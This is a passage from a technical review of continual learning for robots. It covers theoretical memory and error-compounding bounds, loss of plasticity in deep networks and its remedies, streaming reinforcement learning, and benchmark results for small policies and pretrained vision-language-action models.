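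In these benchmarks, every method gets the same images whatever it predicts. This makes comparisons fair, but the benchmarks don't test how errors compound or what happens to a replay buffer when the learner's own behaviour fills it. For example, a picking arm that starts to avoid package edges stops collecting examples of edge grasps, so replay can only rehearse the old ones. Keeping the buffer balanced is also harder for a robot, because its movements don't come sorted into categories.

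## What theory says about learning without end

Theory offers one reason why plain replay kept beating weight penalties in the image experiments. In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) worked out what a learner would need to never forget a task, whatever tasks it was given.

### Never forgetting anything

Under their definition, a learner is "optimal" if, after every task, its weights meet a set standard on all the tasks so far, such as an average error below some limit. The standard can be low, but the definition is still very demanding because the learner must meet it for any sequence of tasks, including unrelated ones.

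Suppose a gripper has only one adjustable setting, its force, and each kind of package tolerates a certain range (the numbers are invented):

- Boxes: 10 to 30 newtons
- Bags: 5 to 15 newtons
- Tubes: 12 to 20 newtons

After learning boxes, the gripper might settle on 20. Bags rule out everything above 15, so it moves down to, say, 10. Tubes come next and need at least 12. If the learner has kept only its current setting, it can't know that 12 is safe for the earlier packages and that 18 would burst the bags. It needs to record the whole range that works for the earlier packages, 10 to 15, because the next task could require any part of it.

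This is roughly what Knoblauch and colleagues mean by perfect memory. The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every distinct kind of solution that the past tasks haven't ruled out, but it doesn't have to keep every image. Two numbers are enough for the gripper, but in a network with millions of weights the permitted region can have almost any shape and generally has no short description.

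The other half of the result concerns computation. To learn a new task, the learner has to find a point where the region that suits the old tasks overlaps with the region that suits the new one. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They claim this even for linear models, where the regions are polytopes (shapes with flat faces). That seems too strong, because finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is linear programming, which has fast algorithms. A linear learner that stored all its inequalities could therefore find suitable weights quickly. NP-hardness is more plausible for neural networks, but fitting a network to a single dataset is already hard in the worst case and ordinary training usually works anyway, so the memory result probably matters more for robots.

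Approximate replay can work because it approximates the memory, which in effect turns all the tasks so far into one. According to Knoblauch and colleagues, this works well if a single task is easy to learn and the weights that suit the stored sample nearly match those that suit all the old tasks. For example, a few stored boxes and bags would let the gripper test 12 newtons on both. A penalty such as EWC only pulls the setting back towards its old value, which amounts to guessing the shape of the permitted range. Knoblauch and colleagues think this guess is usually badly wrong, especially after many tasks. That fits the benchmark results, although some penalties lost there partly because they needed more computation.

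*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (2022) proves a related limit for learners that may make some errors. A learner that goes through k tasks once needs memory on the order of

k × d × b / ε bits,

where ε is the permitted error, b the size of one example in bits, and d a measure of how complex the possible rules are. Since learning one task takes roughly d/ε examples, this amounts to keeping a small training set for every task. Twice as many tasks need twice as much memory. Going through the sequence several times reduces the requirement sharply, and after a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, it is close to that of a single task. (The learner must be free to use a prediction rule of a different form from the rules it is trying to learn.) A kitchen robot that sees the same cups every day gets something like these extra rounds, though less neatly.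 This may be part of the reason why forgetting was so much milder on CORe50 when the objects came back.

Both results describe the worst case. A robot's tasks share one body, one set of cameras and the same physics, so a learner probably needs much less memory than the bounds suggest. How much less depends on how similar the tasks are, which neither result measures.

### One mistake leads to the next

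An image classifier with a 1 percent error rate makes about one mistake per hundred photographs. A robot with the same error rate can do far worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell's that explains why. A policy imitates an expert for T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε. Then

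cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + ε × T².

The argument goes as follows:

1. Until its first mistake, the policy sees the same kinds of states as the expert, so its average error rate is ε.
2. A mistake can take it to a state that nobody demonstrated, where its training guarantees nothing.
3. In the worst case it never recovers, and every remaining step costs 1. That is at most T.
4. It has T opportunities to make the first mistake, so the expected extra cost is at most T × ε × T.

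With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is the highest cost possible. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the chance of 100 steps without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Even if the policy could never recover from a mistake, it would lose only about 37 steps on average (the match with 37 percent is a coincidence). The bound is higher because it also covers a policy that always gets the first step wrong and would get the other 99 right. Its average error is also 1 percent, but it fails at the first step and incurs the full cost of 100.

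Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy trains on the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task and gets into states of its own making.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action that they would have taken there.
4. A new policy trains on all the data so far, old and new, and the process returns to step 2.

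After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a better bound:

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner's own policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1, the main term is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, down from 100. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover, the main term is 5. If some mistakes cannot be corrected, u can be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the earlier one.

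At the picking station, u is small if missed packages stay on the belt and large if they can fall off. A guard rail might therefore improve the bound as much as better training would.

The guarantee also requires an expert to label awkward states, and the error rate in those states may well be higher than 0.01. The number of rounds has to grow roughly with u × T. The proof assumes that the training error is strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. DAgger still did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* Robots that learn from human corrections rely on the same principle. DAgger keeps all its data, so it is in effect replay with an unlimited buffer.

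Later theoretical results differ on how serious the problem is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the square of T comes partly from how training counts errors. If training counts each action as right or wrong, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost can grow with T². With the logarithmic loss, which depends on how much probability the policy gave to the expert's action, it grows only with T, so a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. This result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that one policy serves for every step. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions, asking the expert for labels along the way can't improve on plain imitation. Foster and colleagues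 still expect such labels to help in practice, and think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A policy can press exactly the right button in a game, but it will never reproduce a joint movement exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with T, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grew by 10 percent per step would reach about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

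The proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. A smooth, deterministic policy that does copy the expert will make one of the two systems unstable.

The result depends on the type of policy, so some other types can avoid it. These include action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states also help. In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a diffusion policy beat plain imitation, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Sending no commands at all eventually beat every learned policy, because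 the disturbances died out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and wider data collection as remedies. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method can avoid exponential error from demonstrations alone.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Simchowitz and colleagues built their system to be hard, while Foster and colleagues also tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that longer episodes did not make imitation worse. So good demonstrations may be enough for placing boxes on a shelf. The case for training on the robot's own states is strongest for tasks like balancing, where small errors grow by themselves.

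### Problems where the best learner never stops

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. In such problems, no single policy is good enough to keep, whereas DAgger ends with a policy meant to be kept.

The formal definition starts with a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one behaviour for every setting of the weights. Learning means switching between these behaviours in response to experience. In the plainer wording of *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), an agent stops learning if it eventually adopts one behaviour permanently. A problem is continual if all the best available agents keep switching forever.

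Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world with ten hidden versions, each with its own walls and rewards. The version has a 0.1 percent chance of changing at each step, so it changes about once every 1,000 steps, and the agent isn't told when this happens. They compared two agents that differed only in how far each new experience moved their estimates. One kept this step size constant at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which they call unsurprising. The definition also applies to labelling photographs. If one fixed classifier can do as well as any learner on the whole stream of photographs, the problem isn't continual, however long the stream lasts.

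Under this definition, whether a problem is continual depends on the choice of basis. If the picking arm's policy sees only camera images, no fixed set of weights will be right for both a new suction cup and a leaking one, so the best learner keeps updating. If the policy also gets a pressure reading and a memory of recent picks, one fixed set of weights might compensate for any amount of wear. The problem is then no longer continual, even though the cup still wears out. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem becomes an ordinary one under some other choice of basis.

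They reply that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what engineers can build. That is reasonable, but it means a robot's need for continual learning depends partly on its sensors and its network, and a better sensor may be cheaper than a learning algorithm.

The definition also doesn't specify how to learn. A robot that updated its weights every night and forgot everything would also never stop learning. "Never" refers to infinite time, whereas a warehouse arm has to last perhaps ten years.

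Some researchers want to go further and replace the standard mathematics. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the rules stay fixed and the current state contains everything relevant to the future. An optimal policy then exists, and learning can end once the agent finds it. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the Markov decision process and three other traditional foundations conflict with the aims of continual learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use a model in which the response to an action may depend on everything that has happened, and the agent can never return to an earlier point. This is closer to a robot's actual situation, but many proofs that learning methods converge rely on the Markov assumption, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to find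 out which of them still hold.

### A world too big to finish learning

In the grid world, learning never ends because the world keeps changing. Javed and Sutton made a more general claim in 2024, the big world hypothesis. They hold that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, so every fixed policy is a compromise. An agent should therefore keep adjusting to the part of the world it is currently in (tracking) instead of looking for one final answer (converging).

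The gripper with a single setting shows how this can work. Suppose boxes come every morning and are best gripped at 20 newtons, while bags come every afternoon and are best gripped at 10. A policy that converges to the average, 15, is off by 5 all day. One that tracks uses 20 in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, and is wrong only briefly after each change. Yet the environment as a whole doesn't change, since every day is the same. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sutton and others in which tracking beat converging even in an unchanging environment, because the agent's observations didn't reveal everything about its state.

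The tracking gripper "forgets" boxes every lunchtime without harm. It fails the standard set by Knoblauch and colleagues, which requires a learner to pass every task at all times. Tracking requires only good performance on whatever is on the belt now. The right standard depends on the job. If a single fragile box may turn up among the afternoon's bags, the arm needs its old skill immediately and has no time to relearn it.

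The argument for tracking also depends on the gripper's limitations. If it could tell boxes from bags, one fixed rule would handle both. The hypothesis therefore requires a world too complex for any agent to capture fully, even a very large one.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, try to establish this mathematically. They treat the agent as a small part of a computation that also simulates its surroundings, so the environment is bigger than the agent however much the agent grows. They then give the agent a goal called interactivity:

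interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Interactivity is high when what the agent does is complex but its past makes it predictable. K can't be computed in general, so the working version uses prediction errors. It takes the error of a predictor that has stopped learning and subtracts the error of one that continues. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

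The second part of the theorem follows almost directly from the goal, though, since an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that a warehouse arm whose goal is to move parcels must learn forever. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other behaviours. Their experiment is a more practical contribution. In it, an agent that observed only its own actions had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to keep doing this, while deep linear networks succeeded and improved with size. The failure is consistent with evidence that ordinary networks can lose plasticity.

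Behdin and colleagues argue more narrowly for continual learning where an agent can't reach the best policy with its resources but still receives a reliable reward after deployment. They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. After deployment, conditions change because of the agent's own actions, new goals, situations that training never covered, and outside causes such as wear. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning still worked.

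This is a good argument for adapting to wear, but rust is a change in the world, and even a small world can change. The need for a reliable reward also excludes many robots. Behdin and colleagues concede that a robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in a factory but very little in a home. Amazon's arms come closer to meeting the condition because they get automatic feedback on each pick.

### Whether pretraining could be enough

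The opposing view is that a large pretrained model may already cover most of what a robot will meet, because a job has limited variety even if the world's is endless. A picking arm has to deal with the outsides of packages, and after enough millions of them, a new one may rarely differ in a way that matters. If so, a fixed model with occasional retraining would be good enough.

Behdin and colleagues answer that pretraining gives a robot a better start but can't prepare it for everything that happens over a long deployment. They accept that a model with fixed weights might adapt through its context, the recent information it receives as input, but leave open whether this is enough. They object to periodic retraining mainly because people decide when it happens. An owner may not mind that if performance doesn't drop much between rounds.

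*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes a property that could help settle the matter. In a big world, a larger agent always does substantially better, with error falling as a power of capacity. If error were inversely proportional to capacity, for example, each doubling of capacity would halve the error, however large the agent already was. The gains would still shrink in absolute terms. Cutting a robot's missed picks from 2 percent to 1 percent saves 100 packages in ten thousand, while cutting them from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent saves one. The robot's owner could reasonably stop caring about further gains long before the robot had learned all it could.

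A more direct test would compare two copies of the same policy, one fixed and one still learning, over many months at the same kind of station, then repeat the comparison with much larger models. If the fixed copy missed 2 percentage points more picks than the learning copy at the first size, 1 point more at ten times that size and 0.1 points more at a hundred times, that would support the view that pretraining can cover most of the job. A gap that stayed at 2 points would favour the big world hypothesis. Researchers would also have to replace the suction cups regularly, because a gap caused by worn cups would show only that the arm has to adapt to wear.

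## Long training runs that test whether networks can go on learning

A policy that keeps learning is better than a fixed one only while it can still learn, which under the big world hypothesis would have to be forever. After enough training on changing data, ordinary networks often learn new tasks worse than a freshly initialised network does. This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, since a network could still perform well on every old task and be unable to learn a new one.

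### Thousands of pairs of photographs

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) provide the most thorough evidence in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They turned ImageNet's photographs into a long sequence of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, going through the set 250 times. They then tested it on 200 other images of the same two categories and moved on to the next pair. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, and the test never covers old pairs, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

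With ordinary training, the network scored up to 88 percent on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it scored close to or below a linear network, which has no hidden layers. This happened with every step size (how far each update moves the weights) the researchers chose.

Another of their experiments resembles how a company might update a product. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on five categories from CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time while keeping all the old images. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same images. The earlier training helped until there were 40 categories and did harm after that. With all 100 categories, the continuing network's accuracy was 5 percent lower than the fresh one's. So storing all the old data, which is the best protection against forgetting, did not prevent loss of plasticity.

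### An ant on changing ground

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards efficiently. Every 2 million time steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that collects a batch of recent experience, updates the policy and discards the batch. PPO did well until the first change of friction, then got worse and worse. Better settings for Adam, the method that computes the weight updates, delayed the decline but did not stop it.

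The ant failed even on a floor that never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This was partly forgetting, because the ant lost a way of walking it had already learned. Its inability to learn to walk again is the loss of plasticity. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, which may be why the problem got little attention earlier.

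### What changes inside the network

During the decline, some units died, meaning they output zero for every input. A dead unit passes back no error signal, so the weights leading into it stop changing. In a test with 800 tasks of scrambled handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died at one step size. The weights also kept growing, and large weights tend to slow learning.

The third change was a fall in the effective rank of the representation, roughly the number of different signals that a layer's units carry. To calculate it, the researchers take the layer's outputs for 2,000 examples, find the strength of each independent direction in them (the singular values), and divide by the total to get shares p_k. Then

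effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k × ln p_k).

Four equally strong directions give a rank of 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the strength and the other three have 1 percent each, the rank is about 1.2, and most of the units are redundant.

These signs are useful warnings, but they don't fully explain the failure. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave about the same readings as networks trained the ordinary way but lost more plasticity.

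### Replacing the least useful units

A new network has small random weights and varied units, and training gradually removes both advantages. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps restoring them in a small part of the network. After each ordinary update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the unit's usefulness score: new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights).
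2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies by a very small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes one, it picks the old-enough unit with the lowest score and subtracts one from the total.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its age and score.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3 at this step. If its score was 0.4, it falls to 0.399. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Its score therefore also starts at zero, and without the age limit it would be the next unit replaced.

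The method replaces very few units. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last hidden layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, so about one unit was replaced every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in that experiment. On the ImageNet pairs, the method still worked after 5,000 tasks. It reached its best accuracy on the last task after ten passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125.

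On the ant, the researchers combined the method with a slight pull of all weights towards zero, because on its own it was too sensitive to its settings. The method also does nothing to prevent forgetting, because it scores units only on current data. A unit that recognises Christmas decorations, for example, would get a low score in July.

### Simpler remedies

L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero, is standard practice and often helps. It kept the network improving over 5,000 ImageNet pairs. On the ant, it worked only when the pull was so strong that the policy got stuck at a mediocre way of walking. Shrink and Perturb, which combines the same pull with small random changes to the weights, almost entirely prevented the loss of learning ability on scrambled digits, but too much noise made things worse.

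Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, pull each weight towards its own initial value instead:

L(θ) = L_train(θ) + λ × Σ_i (θ_i − θ_0,i)²

θ_0,i is the value of weight i before any training. The formula resembles the EWC penalty without the importance values, but it pulls the weights toward their starting values to preserve the network's ability to learn, whereas EWC is meant to preserve performance on old tasks. A weight that no longer affects the error drifts back to its starting value.

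The method matched or beat continual backpropagation on four of five sequences of image tasks. It has one setting to tune and needs no scores or ages, so it is probably the first thing to try with a small network. Kumar and colleagues used small networks and did not test reinforcement learning or forgetting. For a VLA, random initial weights would be a poor anchor because they would pull the network away from what it learned in pretraining. The pretrained weights are the obvious alternative, but these experiments don't show whether they would preserve plasticity as well as random ones do.

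In Dohare and colleagues' tests, networks lost more of their ability to learn when trained with some popular tools, including Adam, dropout and one form of normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network). Layer normalization, a different form, reduced this loss somewhat in Kumar and colleagues' tests, and it is central to the methods for learning from a stream.

### Learning from each observation once

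Streaming reinforcement learning updates the network after every action and then discards the experience. This suits a robot with little memory, but until recently it rarely worked with deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) limited standard algorithms to storing one step of experience. On 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, these algorithms mostly did little better than acting at random, even with the best of 30 settings for each task.

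Their remedy, Stream-X, rescales observations and rewards to a common range, uses layer normalization, starts with most connections at zero, and limits the size of each update. If u is the change that the learning rule proposes for a weight, the program keeps a slowly fading record of the largest recent proposal and divides by it:

v_new = max(β × v_old, |u|)

change in the weight = α × u / v_new

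The change can therefore never exceed α. If proposed changes are usually around 1 and one has a size of 100, v jumps to 100 and the weight still moves by only α. With β at 0.99995, v then takes about 14,000 steps to fall by half, so a single outlier makes later updates smaller for a while. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper that builds on this work, explores choosing step sizes based on their effect on the network's output.

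With the same settings for every task, Stream-X often matched algorithms that store experience. One version learned the video game Pong from pixels on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory and won about 97 percent of its last games.

Elsayed and colleagues also ran the ant on a floor that alternated between high and low friction every 2 million steps, for ten periods. Their streaming learner recovered after every change, and each time a floor came back, it did at least as well as it had the time before. SAC, an algorithm that replays a million stored steps, learned to walk on the first floor but collapsed at the first switch. Plain replay did very well on photographs, where old examples stay correct, but here much of the buffer came from the previous floor after a switch. That can't be the whole explanation, because SAC stayed poor after its buffer had refilled, and smaller buffers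 did not fix the problem. The researchers suggest that loss of plasticity may have caused PPO's weaker results, but say the experiment doesn't prove it.

The 2026 revision of the paper includes an experiment in which a physical version of the ant learned to turn towards a fixed heading, in a laboratory where people came and went and daylight faded. The robot used its joint sensors and a camera, whose images were processed by a frozen pretrained network, and it returned automatically to a random position after each two-minute attempt. After six hours it still stopped at a consistent angle from the target, but by ten hours the error was nearly gone. This shows that streaming learning can work on hardware for 11 hours. It is weak evidence about plasticity, because the goal never changed and the run was short. At an assumed 20 actions a second, 11 hours is about 800,000 steps, less than half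 the number that the simulated ant spent on one floor.

A deployed robot would more likely start from a pretrained policy. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) pretrained simulated robots, changed something abruptly, and let them adapt for 1.5 million steps. The table shows success rates (%) for the variant with layer normalization.

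| Change | Before adapting | Best during adaptation | Average during adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, one leg stuck | 0 | 86.4 | 53.8 |
| Four-legged robot, goals moved | 0 | 84.8 | 43.6 |
| Arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 0 | 78.4 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid moving a box, joints impaired | 8.0 | 24.8 | 12.2 |

The best figure overstates performance because it is the highest of about 150 noisy tests. The average is more informative for a robot that has to work throughout. On the cube task, every variant recovered and then slid back to around 20 percent, which would be a serious fault in a factory. Adding continual backpropagation to a variant without layer normalization sped up recovery when the walking robot's goals moved, but it also caused the largest drop in performance before anything had changed. Vitchutripop and colleagues tested a single change per run, so they measured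 how well a policy adapts once, not whether it can still adapt after years of changes.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the networks above are tiny by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent words. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight languages, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

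At first, learning other languages made Vietnamese easier. Eventually the trend reversed in every model, and it did so later in larger ones. The turning point roughly followed

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token tasks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and others, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite. In that study, models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while those with 7 billion showed no consistent effect at 2 trillion.

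The effect was small, however, with the largest model gaining a little over 1.5 percent from earlier training before the trend turned. The prediction for 7 billion weights also extends the formula to a model 22 times larger than any in the experiment. Three smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so a VLA may lose some of its plasticity in pretraining, before it controls a robot.

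Short task sequences show little about whether a network can go on learning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, another 2026 paper, fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights on mathematics, programming and question answering, for 20 passes each. The later tasks became slightly harder to fit, but the loss of plasticity was limited. No one seems to have run a comparable long test on a VLA. Robot task sequences usually have about ten tasks, and studies such as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* focus on whether old skills survive.

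### Whether deployed robots run long enough

Loss of plasticity may never be a problem for many deployed systems. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on everything. A VLA's developers can instead start every update from the same stored checkpoint, which takes less computation. Either way, no round starts from the previous round's weights, so any loss of plasticity does not carry over. Dohare and colleagues also expect their method to help little with ordinary fine-tuning, which involves few tasks.

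This is a good reply for large models that restart from a fixed checkpoint, but it is weaker if each round continues from the last round's weights, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment. There the harm appeared after eight rounds, or about 180,000 updates. The 2,000 ImageNet pairs took 6 million updates. An owner who ran 20,000 updates a month would reach 180,000 in nine months and 6 million in 25 years. A large pretrained model would probably keep learning for longer than these small networks, but nobody knows how much longer.

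The reply doesn't apply to a small network that learns continuously on the robot. The simulated ant performed well for 3 million steps, and after 20 million it failed every time. At 20 actions a second, 3 million steps would take 42 hours and 20 million would take less than 12 days.

To test the reply, researchers could update two copies of a policy on the same growing collection of data. One would continue from its latest weights and the other would restart from the original checkpoint each time. At intervals, both would train on the same new task for the same number of updates. The original checkpoint is a better comparison than a network with random weights, because a pretrained model could lose much of its plasticity and still learn faster than such a network.

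For a small network learning on the robot, the run should last at least 20 million steps, or about two weeks of continuous operation. For a policy that people update in rounds, 1 million updates over 20 rounds would match the whole CIFAR-100 run, and 6 million would match the ImageNet one. If the language formula holds for VLAs, a model with 7 billion weights would need more than 9 trillion tokens, including pretraining, to reach its turning point. At an assumed 256 tokens per image, the picking arm's four cameras would produce about 0.9 billion tokens a shift, so one arm would need about 28 years of daily shifts to supply that many. A thousand arms sharing a policy would need about ten days, or ten months if training used only one frame in thirty. A model with 314 million weights should reach its turning point after roughly 700 billion tokens, so a small VLA is the more practical place to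 start.

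## Simulated robots learning one task after another

Experiments with simulated robots mostly test whether a policy can learn a short series of tasks without losing the ability to do the first ones. The policy acts in the simulation, so its errors can compound, unlike in the image benchmarks.

### The test beds

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated arm, such as closing a faucet or placing an object on a shelf. The arm practises each task in turn for a million steps of reinforcement learning, then repeats the whole sequence. Its body, the format of its observations and the meaning of its commands never change. It receives no images, only 12 numbers for the positions of the gripper and the objects. The program signals every change of task, and the network has a separate output layer for each task.

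| Method | Success at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 5 | 73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 60 | 2 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 80 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past data | 12 | 7 | −1.34 |
| Joint training, with rescaled rewards | 65 | – | – |

Forward transfer here compares a policy's learning speed with that of a policy starting from scratch. Replay, which did well on photographs, almost failed. The algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and needs it only for the current task. EWC and PackNet let the critic forget past tasks, but replay made it fit all of them. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that fitting the critic to past tasks caused replay's poor result.

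Forward transfer for sequential fine-tuning fell from 0.32 in the first pass through the tasks to 0.08 in the second, although the arm had already practised all of them. The cause may have been loss of plasticity, or that the program emptied its memory at each change of task and began by exploring at random. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) points out that the original tasks had faults in their reward functions, which a later version fixed, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

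*CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) combines three sets of video games with a simulated home. Three of the four task sequences in the home change one thing at a time: the room, the type of chore or the object. The agent picks from 12 commands, such as "move ahead" or "slice object", and the simulator selects the right object for it, so the test requires little arm control. Even so, agents learned something on the first task of each sequence and almost nothing on most later ones, so their forgetting scores mean little. In the games, a replay method forgot much less than training with no protection against forgetting, so the failure of replay in Continual World doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning.

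A newer suite by Denker (2026), in *CRoSS*, has a wheeled robot as well as an arm, and can simulate almost any sensor. Most recent work on VLAs uses LIBERO, however. Its standard suites have ten tasks each:

- **Spatial.** The robot always puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction specifies one by its position.
- **Object.** The robot always puts a grocery item in a basket, and the item changes.
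- **Goal.** The objects and their layout stay the same, but the instruction changes, for example from opening a drawer to turning on the stove.
- **Long**, also called LIBERO-10. The tasks have more steps and take place in different scenes. In one, the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door.

The simulator decides whether an attempt succeeded by checking logical statements such as On(bowl, plate).

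In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested small policies on these suites. On Goal, the average loss was 82 points with sequential fine-tuning, 48 with EWC, 34 with replay and 6 with PackNet. EWC did worse than its figure suggests, because the policy learned new tasks poorly. Replacing the instructions with labels such as "Task 5" made no significant difference, which suggests that the policies used the instructions only to tell the tasks apart. Pretraining on 90 other LIBERO tasks sometimes made later learning worse.

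### Large pretrained models with a little replay

Larger models with much broader pretraining gave different results. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compares two VLAs of about 3 billion weights each, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with three policies of 15 to 26 million weights that had no robot pretraining. All five models learned a suite of ten tasks from demonstrations, and half of each training batch came from a replay buffer. The buffer held 1,000, 100 or 10 frames per old task, which is about 20, 2 or 0.2 percent of the data.

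The table gives averages over Spatial, Object and Goal, with losses averaged over all later stages.

| Policy | Success just after learning, 20% replay (%) | Loss, 20% replay (points) | Loss, 2% replay (points) | Loss, 0.2% replay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 83.6 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 95.3 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 74.7 |
| Small diffusion policy | 77.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| Small transformer | 65.4 | 26.2 | 46.3 | 71.0 |
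| Small vision transformer | 57.2 | 18.9 | 49.2 | 59.7 |

With 20 percent of the old data, the VLAs forgot almost nothing. On the Long suite, π0 improved on old tasks by 6.8 points, while GR00T lost 5.9 points and the small policies lost about 20.

The VLAs and the small policies differed most clearly with the 2 percent buffer, which holds about as many frames as a single demonstration. At that size, the VLAs lost less than half as much as the small policies. The smallest average loss was 4.3 points, for π0 on Object, and GR00T lost 52.5 of its 85.4 points on Long. The paper therefore overstates the results when it gives 2 percent as an example of a buffer with which VLAs often forget nothing. Ten frames per task were too few for any policy.

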